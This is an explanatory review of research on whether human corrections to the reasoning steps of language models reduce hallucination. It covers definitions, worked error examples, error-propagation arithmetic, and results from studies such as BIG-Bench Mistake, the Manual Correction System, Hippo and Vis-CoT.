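# Human feedback on the reasoning steps of language models as a way to reduce hallucination

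## What is a hallucination in a chain of reasoning, and where can a person intervene?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Earlier tokens stay in the text, so even if the model later says that a date was wrong, the wrong date remains part of the input for everything that follows.

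A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that turn text into probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model with demonstrations, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. When someone then types a question, it changes only the text the model works from, called its context, and leaves the parameters unchanged.

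Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A step is one unit of this text that a reader can judge separately, usually a sentence or a line. Where one step ends is partly a matter of convention, so a line with two sums in it may count as one step or two. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, list several ways to divide a trace, including splitting it at sentences or blank lines and having another model divide it.

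There are two main ways to get a model to produce a trace. One is through the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sums are written out before the total of eleven. The model then wrote out its own steps in the same way, without any change to its parameters.

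A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple example, a model named R1-Zero. For each question, the training procedure sampled sixteen outputs and scored them by rule on whether the final answer matched the known one and whether the reasoning and answer were marked off in the required format. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were correct. The procedure then made outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

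Written steps are useful because a single pass through the network performs a limited amount of computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model that writes down a partial result can base later computation on it, and can take more steps on a harder problem. The model can also base later steps on a wrong partial result, just as it would on a right one.

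### False, unsupported or badly inferred

A hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the evidence supplied with the task. The definition has two parts because the term developed around two kinds of task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source text, and treats factuality, meaning truth about the world, separately. As people began using models to answer open-ended questions, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguished factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination.

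Researchers still define hallucination differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves the term for a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, and treats factuality as a separate concept. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) define it by whether the content has support under whatever standard the task sets.

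Whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. Suppose a user supplies a page from a Paris guidebook and tells the model to answer from that page alone. If the page gives no completion date for the Eiffel Tower and the model writes 1889, the statement is true but unsupported. If the page misprints the date as 1887 and the model copies it, the statement is supported but false. Both count as hallucinations under the two-part definition, but the person checking needs a different reference for each. For questions with no designated source, Yu and colleagues caution that failing to find a claim anywhere does not make it false, so a checker needs a third verdict, "unknown".

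How a bad step arises within a trace also matters. A premise error is a step that introduces a false or unsupported fact. An inference error is a step that does not follow from the steps before it, such as an arithmetic mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier make nearly the same distinction, using the terms groundedness and validity, and show that the same sentence can be either kind of error. For example, the false statement that Einstein died in 1965 contradicts its source if the question gives the year as 1955, but it is a bad inference if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

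Researchers disagree about whether a bad inference is a hallucination. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, count calculation errors as one of six types of hallucination, along with fabrication and contradiction of known facts. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "logic-based hallucination" for output that may have correct facts but connects them with faulty reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that other authors restrict "hallucination" to content that the source does not support. Under the two-part definition, a wrong sum qualifies because it is a false statement, but a bad inference that reaches a true conclusion is a reasoning error that contains no false statement. This is one reason to be careful with claims that a method "reduces hallucination", since the method may have improved a model's arithmetic but not its knowledge of dates.

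### One question, three faulty traces

The example question is how many years the Eiffel Tower had stood when Queen Victoria died, counted by subtracting calendar years. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Construction of the Eiffel Tower*, work began in January 1887 and finished on 31 March 1889. Victoria died on 22 January 1901, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, so the answer is 12. The tower was then about two months short of its twelfth anniversary, so someone counting completed years would say 11. If the question didn't specify the counting method, two careful people could label the same step differently, and each could defend their label.

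A sound trace states the two years, subtracts one from the other and answers 12. Here are three that go wrong.

| | False date | Wrong subtraction | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: year the tower was complete | 1887 | 1889 | 1887 |
| Step 2: year Victoria died | 1901 | 1901 | 1901 |
| Step 3: subtraction | 1901 − 1887 = 14 | 1901 − 1889 = 22 | 1901 − 1887 = 12 |
| Answer | 14 | 22 | 12 |

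The false-date trace gives the year building began as the year it ended. This premise error is the only new mistake in the trace, since 1901 minus 1887 is 14. The answer is wrong because of propagation, in which later steps reuse an earlier error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "native" error, which is wrong in itself, from an "accumulation" error, a step that is valid in isolation but rests on something false. In these terms, the date is a native error and the subtraction is an accumulation error.

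In the wrong-subtraction trace, both dates are right, but the subtraction contains a borrowing error. A person can catch this error by redoing the subtraction with a calculator, but has to look up the dates in an encyclopedia to catch the error in the false-date trace.

The trace whose errors cancel is awkward to correct. It has the false date, but its subtraction comes out two too low, which makes up the difference. Someone who correctly repairs the subtraction but leaves the date alone changes the answer from the correct 12 to 14. Such traces occur in practice. Wei and colleagues found traces that reached the right answer by coincidence, and the error scheme in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has a category for correct conclusions from false premises.

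A false step does not always lead to later errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a reasoning model's response to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The model considers a candle, which it falsely describes as being ground down as it burns. It then drops the candle and settles on a coffee bean, so the mistake never reaches the answer. Yu and colleagues accordingly record an error as propagating only when a later step depends on it, not when the same error merely appears again.

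### Where a person can step in

Human feedback can enter at three places, and they differ in what they change. A little notation helps. Write *q* for the question and *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ for the steps. The probability that a model produces a particular trace is a product:

*p*(*s*₁ | *q*) × *p*(*s*₂ | *q*, *s*₁) × *p*(*s*₃ | *q*, *s*₁, *s*₂)

Each factor is the probability of one step given everything to the right of the bar. A person can change what is to the right of the bar or help change *p* itself.

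The most direct method is a trace edit, in which a person changes the text of the trace and the model then continues or answers again. In the false-date trace, a person would replace 1887 with 1889, delete the lines below, and let the model continue. The third step would then depend on the right year, and the wrong year would no longer be in the context. The edit does not change the model's parameters, so if another user asks the same question, the model is as likely as before to write 1887.

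Editing a trace also requires access to it. Yu and colleagues note that providers may show the whole trace, a summary of it, or nothing. Someone who sees a summary can dispute what it contains but cannot locate a mistake in a step it leaves out. Someone who sees only the answer "14" can check it against the known dates but cannot tell which step produced it.

Telling the model in conversation that a step is wrong needs less access and is what most people would do by default. It also changes only the context, but it adds text without removing any. If the trace is still in the context, the model's next reply depends on the question, the false date, the answer 14 and the objection. The person may supply the missing fact, as in "The tower was finished in 1889". If they say only "Your first step is wrong", the model has to produce a replacement from the same parameters that gave 1887.

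The remaining place where a person can intervene is training. People judge or rewrite steps, usually long before a given user asks a question, and developers use the results to adjust the model's parameters. A step label marks a step as right, wrong or neutral. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake meant incorrect information, or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers treated every step before the first major mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. Developers can use such labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new solutions. People can also write good steps themselves, and developers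 can train the language model to imitate them.

Training a model with feedback on each reasoning step is called process supervision. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, as R1-Zero's training did apart from its formatting rule. Under outcome supervision, a trace whose errors cancel out to give a correct answer would earn full reward, and training would make similar traces more likely, even though labeling each step would reveal the errors.

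Because training changes *p*, it also affects the model's answers to questions that no annotator has seen. This makes training attractive, but it also makes the result harder to predict. Labelling the false-date trace may make the model better at this date, better at dates in general, or more inclined to write the kind of steps that annotators approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers often collect user feedback after release and use it to improve their systems. A correction typed into a chat can therefore change the model's parameters too, but only if a developer trains on it.

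### Three things to measure

Whether an intervention works depends on what the researcher counts. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Step correctness is the share of steps that are correct, or sometimes the share of traces with no wrong step. The rate of false claims is the share of factual statements that are untrue or, where the task supplies a source, unsupported by it. The Eiffel Tower traces score differently on each measure. The step counts below cover the three steps before the answer, and the factual claims are the two years and the number of years the tower had stood.

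| | False date | Wrong subtraction | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | no | no | yes |
| Right steps, each judged alone | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Right steps, counting only those before the first mistake | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| False factual claims | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The only trace with a right answer has the worst steps. It also has the same rate of false claims as the wrong-subtraction trace, whose answer was off by ten years. Step correctness can be measured in two ways, depending on whether a sound step built on a false one gets credit. For cases like the cancelling errors, Uesato and colleagues report a "trace error rate", which is the fraction of problems with a correct final answer whose trace contains at least one wrong step. They focus on these cases because anyone who knows the right answer can filter out traces that end in a wrong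 one, but this filter misses traces that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

None of these measures is enough to determine trace faithfulness, which is how closely the written trace reflects what determined the answer. A trace can be correct in every line and still be unfaithful.

The rate of false claims also depends on how much the model writes. A bare "12" contains one claim to check and a full trace contains several, so comparing a terse model with a verbose one is risky. A model can lower its rate by abstaining, that is, by declining to answer when the evidence or its knowledge is insufficient. Abstaining is sometimes the right response, but a model that declined every question would make no false claims and be useless. Yu and colleagues therefore want the error rate among answered questions reported together with coverage, the fraction of questions the model answered.

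## Why should correcting one step improve the answer?

Each step a model writes depends on the text before it, so correcting one early mistake, such as the wrong date in the Eiffel Tower example, can also fix all the steps that follow. How often it does so depends on what else can go wrong and on whether the model would have corrected the mistake on its own.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a right answer is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the model gets about a third of its answers wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step is right with probability *p*, a solution of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ, and the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The success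 rate therefore falls to 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, and after about 69 steps at 99%.

The same arithmetic shows that correcting a step helps much more when that step is the one that went wrong. Guaranteeing one step picked at random raises the probability of a correct answer only to 0.98¹⁹, or 0.68. If the mistake was in step 5, the answer was certain to be wrong before the repair. Afterward, the remaining fifteen steps all come out right with probability 0.98¹⁵, or 0.74. If the mistake was in step 15, only five steps remain and the probability is 0.90.

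Sinha and colleagues note that this calculation assumes a constant, independent chance of error at each step and a model that never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds for real models.

Language models tend to make more errors after they have already made one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% for steps that came after a wrong step and 3.1% for steps that came after a right one. Hard problems could produce that pattern on their own, but Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of earlier mistakes in an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns. Then they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each addition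 separately so that an inherited wrong total didn't count against the model. Larger models were still susceptible, but Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were not.

Models also catch some of their own mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve, cut each model's trace at a set point, inserted material such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and had the same model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, though early insertions did more damage and recovery sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found a larger drop in accuracy, typically 3.7% to 11.4%, when the first step was wrong.

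Models may catch errors that researchers plant more easily than errors they make themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct a mistake more readily when it is presented as someone else's work than when it appears in their own output. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, collected 2,017 traces in which four small non-reasoning models had made an error of their own on maths problems they could sometimes solve. Only 231 of those traces (about 11%) still ended in the right answer. A correction can help models like these the most, because it mostly just saves some text when a model would have recovered anyway.

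### Four conditions for a successful correction

For a correction to turn a wrong answer into a right one, the reviewer has to find the error and supply a right replacement. The model then has to use the replacement, and the remaining steps have to be sound. If each probability is the chance of meeting that condition once the earlier ones hold, the four multiply. Take 0.7 for finding the error, 0.9 for the replacement, 0.8 for the model using it and 0.9 for the remaining steps:

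0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

These figures are illustrative, but they show that a careful reviewer and a model that usually follows corrections can still fix fewer than half of the wrong answers. The last 0.9 is roughly what the accumulation model gives for five remaining steps that are each 98% likely to be correct.

To correct an error, a reviewer has to find the step where it began. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become noticeable only through its consequences. Someone reading the false-date trace, for example, might see that 14 years is too long and rewrite the subtraction, which was correct. Once the source is fixed, the model also has to redo any later calculations that reused the error because, as Yu and colleagues observe, correcting its first occurrence leaves them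 wrong.

### Corrections that do harm

Reviewers also "correct" steps that were right. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before review, *f* the fraction of those that review fixes, and *h* the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Then

reduction in error = *e*·*f* − (1 − *e*)·*h*

If a model gets 20% of answers wrong (*e* = 0.2), and review fixes 45% of the wrong answers (*f* = 0.45) but spoils 5% of the right ones (*h* = 0.05), then review fixes 9 answers in every hundred and spoils 4, so error falls from 20% to 15%. If the same reviewer checks a model that gets only 5% of answers wrong, review fixes about 2 answers in a hundred and spoils nearly 5, so error rises to 7.5%. Review reduces error only when *e* is above *h*/(*f* + *h*), which here is 10%.

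Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same identity to express the break-even condition as a ratio. At 75% accuracy, the rate of fixing wrong answers has to be more than 3 times the rate of spoiling right ones, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also derives the formula and notes that it matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

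In Reitich's own measurements, the rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones varied widely. Two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved 500 arithmetic problems, and each then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The advice here came from models, but when people give it, the change in accuracy still depends on how many answers are fixed and how many are spoiled.

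A reviewer who changes only wrong answers can't make right ones wrong. Reitich illustrates this with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems, the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. When it revised only the answers known to be wrong, the number rose to 195 instead. But knowing which answers are wrong requires an answer key, and someone who has one usually has little need for the model.

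### Is finding the error the hard part?

Early evidence that correcting one step can improve the answer comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), whose paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn model. The five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets ("Dyck languages"). For each of the first four tasks, the researchers chose 300 traces, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. At least three people marked the first mistake in each trace, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the bracket task.

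In the error-finding test, five models had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% accuracy when the researchers asked it about each step separately. PaLM 2 itself reached at most about 25%.

For the fixing test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The software deleted the trace from that step onward and had the model rewrite the step with more randomness, allowing up to eight attempts to produce a different one. The model then completed the rest. The researchers didn't tell it what was wrong or supply a replacement. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen locations.

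| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Dyck languages | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

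On every task, the model fixed more of its wrong answers when given the true error location than when given a random one, by 7 to 24 percentage points. But the title's "can correct them" is generous. Even with the exact location, the model failed to fix 56% to 82% of its wrong answers, and it could also fix a good part of the others by rewriting from an arbitrary step. True locations also led it to turn some right answers wrong, because some right answers came from flawed traces, like the Eiffel Tower trace whose errors cancel. The rates at which right answers became wrong are rough, since most tasks had only 45 right answers.

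Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly wrong answers, which makes the method look better, and they also work out its effect at other starting accuracies. By the net-effect formula, the procedure would have raised PaLM 2's accuracy on shuffled objects to 68.6% if it had started at 50%, but lowered it to 92.8% if it had started at 99%. They also simulated imperfect locators and found that, on most tasks, the fixing rate exceeded the spoiling rate once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small classifier that they trained on the other tasks located mistakes better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

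Later work has changed what we know about finding errors more than what we know about fixing them. On the same dataset, von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located the first error in 64% of word-sorting traces and in 83% to 92% of traces in the other four tasks. GPT-4 located it in 17% to 62% of traces, depending on the task. The improvement may not extend to every kind of text. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution.

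Theron concludes, like Tyen and colleagues, that detecting errors is the bottleneck. The four small models in Theron's study rated their own progress at 95% or higher, on average, at the step where they first went wrong. Pointing to an error is necessary, but for models of this size it is often not enough. Adding a warning after the faulty step that it seemed to contain an error raised the share of right answers from 21.4% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.4% to 35.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.6% to 13.3% for Mistral-7B and from 3.0% to 43.0% for Phi-4. More than half of the attempts still failed, on problems that each model had solved at least once.

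Flagging the wrong step can also make answers worse. When Theron attached a low confidence rating to correct steps, the share of right answers fell by up to 22.8 points. When models were instructed to re-examine doubtful steps, 28% of a reviewer's flags had to be right to do more good than harm for Qwen, and 81% for Mistral. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that models' own hints about where their errors were lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rate rose, but on only 30 errors.

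### Why a false fact is different from a slip

All five of Tyen and colleagues' tasks give the solver everything it needs in the question, such as the words to sort or the numbers to add. Nearly all the errors are therefore inference errors, which a reader can find and a model can repair from the text alone. Finding or repairing a premise error, such as the tower's false date, requires knowledge from outside the trace.

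Tyen and colleagues' procedure only rewrites the step, which is also less likely to help when the model lacks a fact. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue from earlier studies that gaps in knowledge produce similar errors on every attempt, while slips in reasoning vary between attempts. A model that gets a subtraction wrong may well get it right on a second attempt, but if it doesn't know an obscure date, it is likely to give another wrong one.

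The clearest test is *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), which used software to compare models' claims about chemicals and materials with reference databases. When a claim failed, the software gave the model the correct value and had it try again. The share of wrong answers among the molecular formulas that models gave fell from 22% to 4%. When the software flagged an error and supplied the correct value, models fixed the error 80% to 97% of the time, far more often than when they were told only where it was. Detection varied much more, with the software catching 82% of wrong formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability.

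Polat and colleagues then added a second detector for formation energies, which flagged a value when the model's repeated attempts disagreed but did not supply the correct one. The share of errors caught rose to about 94%, yet the error rate did not fall. This was partly because the detector also flagged many right answers, and partly because the model often replaced one wrong number with another when it tried again, leaving only 46% of the flagged values right. Asking the models to criticise their own work without a database corrected 35 formation energies but made 55 correct ones wrong.

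This experiment counted false claims directly, unlike those that score final answers. Fewer false claims did not always lead to better final answers. Correcting a formula or an energy improved the final answer only when the software could also check the quantity the model derived from it.

Correcting a step during a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so even a successful correction lasts only as long as the conversation. This matters little for a slip in arithmetic, because the model may get the next sum right without help. But if the model lacks a fact, someone will have to notice the gap and supply the fact again in each new conversation.

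## Do people's corrections to the reasoning text raise accuracy?

When people edit a model's reasoning and the model answers again, it usually gets more questions right. Only a few studies have had people do the editing, and the best documented is also the oldest. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) tested a Manual Correction System on twelve datasets. Accuracy rose by 26 points on a spelling puzzle, by 2 to 9 points on arithmetic, and by less than one point on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on facts they don't supply.

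### Choosing which traces to check

Reading every trace is slow, so the system tries to send people only the ones that are likely to be wrong. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the study, first answers each question five times, with enough randomness that the traces differ. Software then selects the 40% of questions whose five answers differ most. For each of these questions, people correct the trace to which the model gave the highest probability. They may modify, add or delete one sentence. GPT-3 then gets the question again with the corrected trace and writes a new answer.

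The measure of disagreement is entropy. If *p*(*a*) is the share of the five traces that end in answer *a*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

where the sum runs over the different answers. Suppose five traces for the Eiffel Tower question end in 12, 12, 12, 14 and 22. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. Five different answers would give the maximum of 1.61, and five identical answers would give 0. That last case is the weak spot. If all five traces contain the same false date and answer 14, the entropy is 0 and the question goes to the bottom of the list.

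For arithmetic, disagreement among a model's answers to the same question is a good warning sign. On AddSub, a set of short addition and subtraction problems, GPT-3 was right 98% of the time when its five answers agreed and 53% of the time when they didn't. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step primary-school word problems, the figures were 93% and 48%. By Cai and colleagues' counts, only about 3% of GPT-3's errors on GSM8K came when all five answers agreed.

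On StrategyQA, about 56% of its errors were on such questions. This is partly because yes-or-no questions allow only two answers, so samples agree more often by chance. But the pattern also fits Arbuzov and colleagues' argument that a gap in knowledge produces much the same error on every attempt. A filter based on disagreement will therefore tend to miss errors caused by such gaps.

### Accuracy by type of problem

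The table gives GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on seven of the twelve datasets. "Voting" means taking the most common of the five answers, with no person involved. In the last column, people checked every trace instead of the top 40%.

| Dataset | One trace | Voting | Edits | Edits and voting | Edits, every trace checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 82.78 | 90.63 | 92.15 | 97.22 | 97.72 |
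| SingleEq | 85.04 | 89.17 | 92.51 | 94.09 | 94.09 |
| GSM8K | 56.48 | 58.85 | 61.56 | 62.92 | 63.76 |
| Letter concatenation | 49.20 | 54.40 | 75.40 | 78.40 | 93.80 |
| Coin flip | 81.40 | 93.20 | 81.40 | 93.20 | 81.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.32 | 76.09 | 73.71 | 77.07 | 74.61 |
| StrategyQA | 60.13 | 61.40 | 60.88 | 62.23 | 60.88 |

The edits helped most on letter concatenation, where the model has to join the last letters of four words. A person can quickly see which letter is wrong, and correcting one sentence is usually enough to fix the answer. Edits made no difference on the coin-flip task, where the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each turned it over or left it alone. Voting fixed well over half of the errors on that task.

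Voting alone beat editing alone on five of the twelve datasets, including both sets of commonsense questions. Cai and colleagues explain that the two methods correct different mistakes. If GPT-3 misreads a question in one sample, it may read the question correctly in the other four, so voting helps. Voting helps less when the model repeats an arithmetic error across samples, but a person can fix that error in seconds.

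Voting and the combined system use the same five traces, so the difference in their accuracy is the fairest estimate of how much people improved it. The difference is 24 points on letter concatenation, 6.6 on AddSub, 4.9 on SingleEq, 4.1 on GSM8K, 1 on CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and 0.8 on StrategyQA.

The last column is the most surprising, because GPT-3 still got 36% of the GSM8K problems wrong after people had checked every trace, and most adults can do primary-school maths. The limit of one sentence per trace probably explains much of this. Cai and colleagues sorted GPT-3's errors by the kind of edit that would fix them. They judged that no such edit could fix 84% of the GSM8K errors, because the model had misread the question, used the wrong formula or put the whole solution together wrongly. The figure was 100% for coin flips and 12% for letter concatenation.

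The paper concludes that correcting single sentences fixes most faulty reasoning traces, but its own tally supports this on only three of twelve datasets. The tally also covers only 108 errors on StrategyQA, where GPT-3's accuracy implies about 900.

StrategyQA matters most for hallucination because its traces have to bring in outside facts. Checking all 2,280 traces raised accuracy from 60.13% to 60.88%, or about 17 more correct answers. The filter can't explain the small gain, since accuracy was the same when people checked only the top 40%. Perhaps the editors didn't look facts up, or correcting one sentence wasn't enough to repair an argument built on a false fact, or GPT-3 repeated its first answer despite the edit. Cai and colleagues report nothing that would distinguish these explanations.

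### How much of the gain is the person's own arithmetic?

Cai and colleagues give one example of each kind of edit, and in all three the edited trace already contains the final answer. In the example of an added sentence, a park has 83 trees, of which 36 are willows and the rest oaks, and the question is how many more oaks than willows there are. GPT-3 correctly calculates that there are 47 oaks but then writes that there are 47 more oaks than willows. The person adds a sentence ending in "47 − 36 = 11", which is the answer, so GPT-3 only has to copy it.

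The other two are similar. In one, the person changes the result of a sum from 303 to 383, which is the answer to the question. In the other, the trace correctly reaches eight oranges but then subtracts nine Skittles, so the person deletes the subtraction and leaves the eight.

Correcting a sum in the reasoning text can be useful, but the rise in accuracy mostly reflects the person's ability to do the sum. It doesn't show much about whether a model reasons better from a corrected premise. To test that, researchers would have to let people correct only the early steps and score what the model writes afterwards.

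It also makes people working alone the natural comparison. Cai and colleagues make this comparison on SingleEq, a set of word problems that each take one equation to solve. An edit took 30 seconds, and the human time in the table averages this over all the problems, including those that nobody checked.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per problem | Human time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one trace | 85.04% | $0.080 | none |
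| GPT-3, vote of ten | 92.49% | $0.800 | none |
| People alone | 93.20% | $0.125 | 60 seconds |
| Edits | 92.51% | $0.505 | 12 seconds |
| Edits and voting | 94.09% | $0.505 | 12 seconds |

People who solved the problems themselves did slightly better than GPT-3 with edited traces, at a quarter of the cost. With voting added to the edits, GPT-3 scored 0.89 points higher than the people, a difference of about five of the 508 problems. GPT-3 could match the accuracy of the edited traces without human help by voting over ten traces instead of five.

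These are 2023 prices, which make the system look worse than it would at today's prices. Of the $0.505, $0.48 pays for six calls to GPT-3 and $0.025 pays for the editor, whose time Cai and colleagues value at $7.50 an hour. If the model were free, editing would cost a fifth as much as having people solve everything. So the system's main benefit on these problems is that it saves human time while being about as accurate as people working alone.

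Cai and colleagues don't say who made the corrections or whether those people could see the right answers. Accuracy didn't fall on any dataset, even one where GPT-3 started at 95% and a careless reviewer could easily have spoiled more answers than they fixed. The reviewers may have been careful. But if they could see the right answers, the results show what happens when someone who knows the answer corrects the model, and most users don't know the answer.

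### Later editing tools

*ReActIn* (Delafor, Gendron and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application that aims to reduce hallucination by letting people rewrite a model's intermediate steps in their own words. The software can use the rewritten steps as worked examples for the model to imitate, put them in place of the original steps, or present them as a reply in the conversation so that the model revises its reasoning.

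Delafor and colleagues planned to compare these methods, with and without human feedback, on four standard tests. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, ARC has school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to. They give no sample size or scores. They mention findings in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that they have "yet to reach the stage of presenting concrete findings". ReActIn is therefore a proposed design and doesn't provide evidence that feedback reduces hallucination. All four tests are also multiple-choice, so they would have scored the chosen answers and not the claims in the reasoning.

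Hippo, by contrast, has been tested in a controlled study, but the study did not measure accuracy. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) present Hippo in *Interactive Reasoning*. It turns the long traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into a tree of topics, and users can edit, add, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo also pauses when the model seems to need information from the user, such as a budget for a holiday. R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

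Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler version that showed the trace as ordinary editable text. They worked on two dilemmas: whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, and whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. Afterwards they rated each system from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
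| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The dilemmas have no right answer, so the study couldn't measure accuracy, and Pang and colleagues say they don't claim the feedback made the output more accurate. They didn't count hallucinations either. People could edit in both conditions, so the ratings compare two ways of editing and don't measure the effect of editing itself. Confidence rose, but a person who has shaped the reasoning may feel surer of the result whether or not it has improved. Pang and colleagues warn that users could steer the model wrong and end up more confident.

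The study does show that participants rarely changed the tree unless Hippo prompted them for input. With the plain text, only four of the sixteen typed in their own experiences or opinions, and the rest deleted text or left it alone. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Cai and colleagues assigned editors to correct traces, but outside an experiment, much of the benefit depends on whether people choose to make corrections.

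*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. Its tool shows the reasoning text as a graph with one box per step. The user can flag a bad step, remove it along with everything that depends on it, or add a new step from which the model continues. With Meta's openly available Llama 2, reported accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 79.5% to 94.1% on StrategyQA, and from 68% to 92% on planning problems. The headline gain of "up to 24 percentage points" comes from the planning test, which consisted of 100 scheduling and travel problems that the researchers created themselves.

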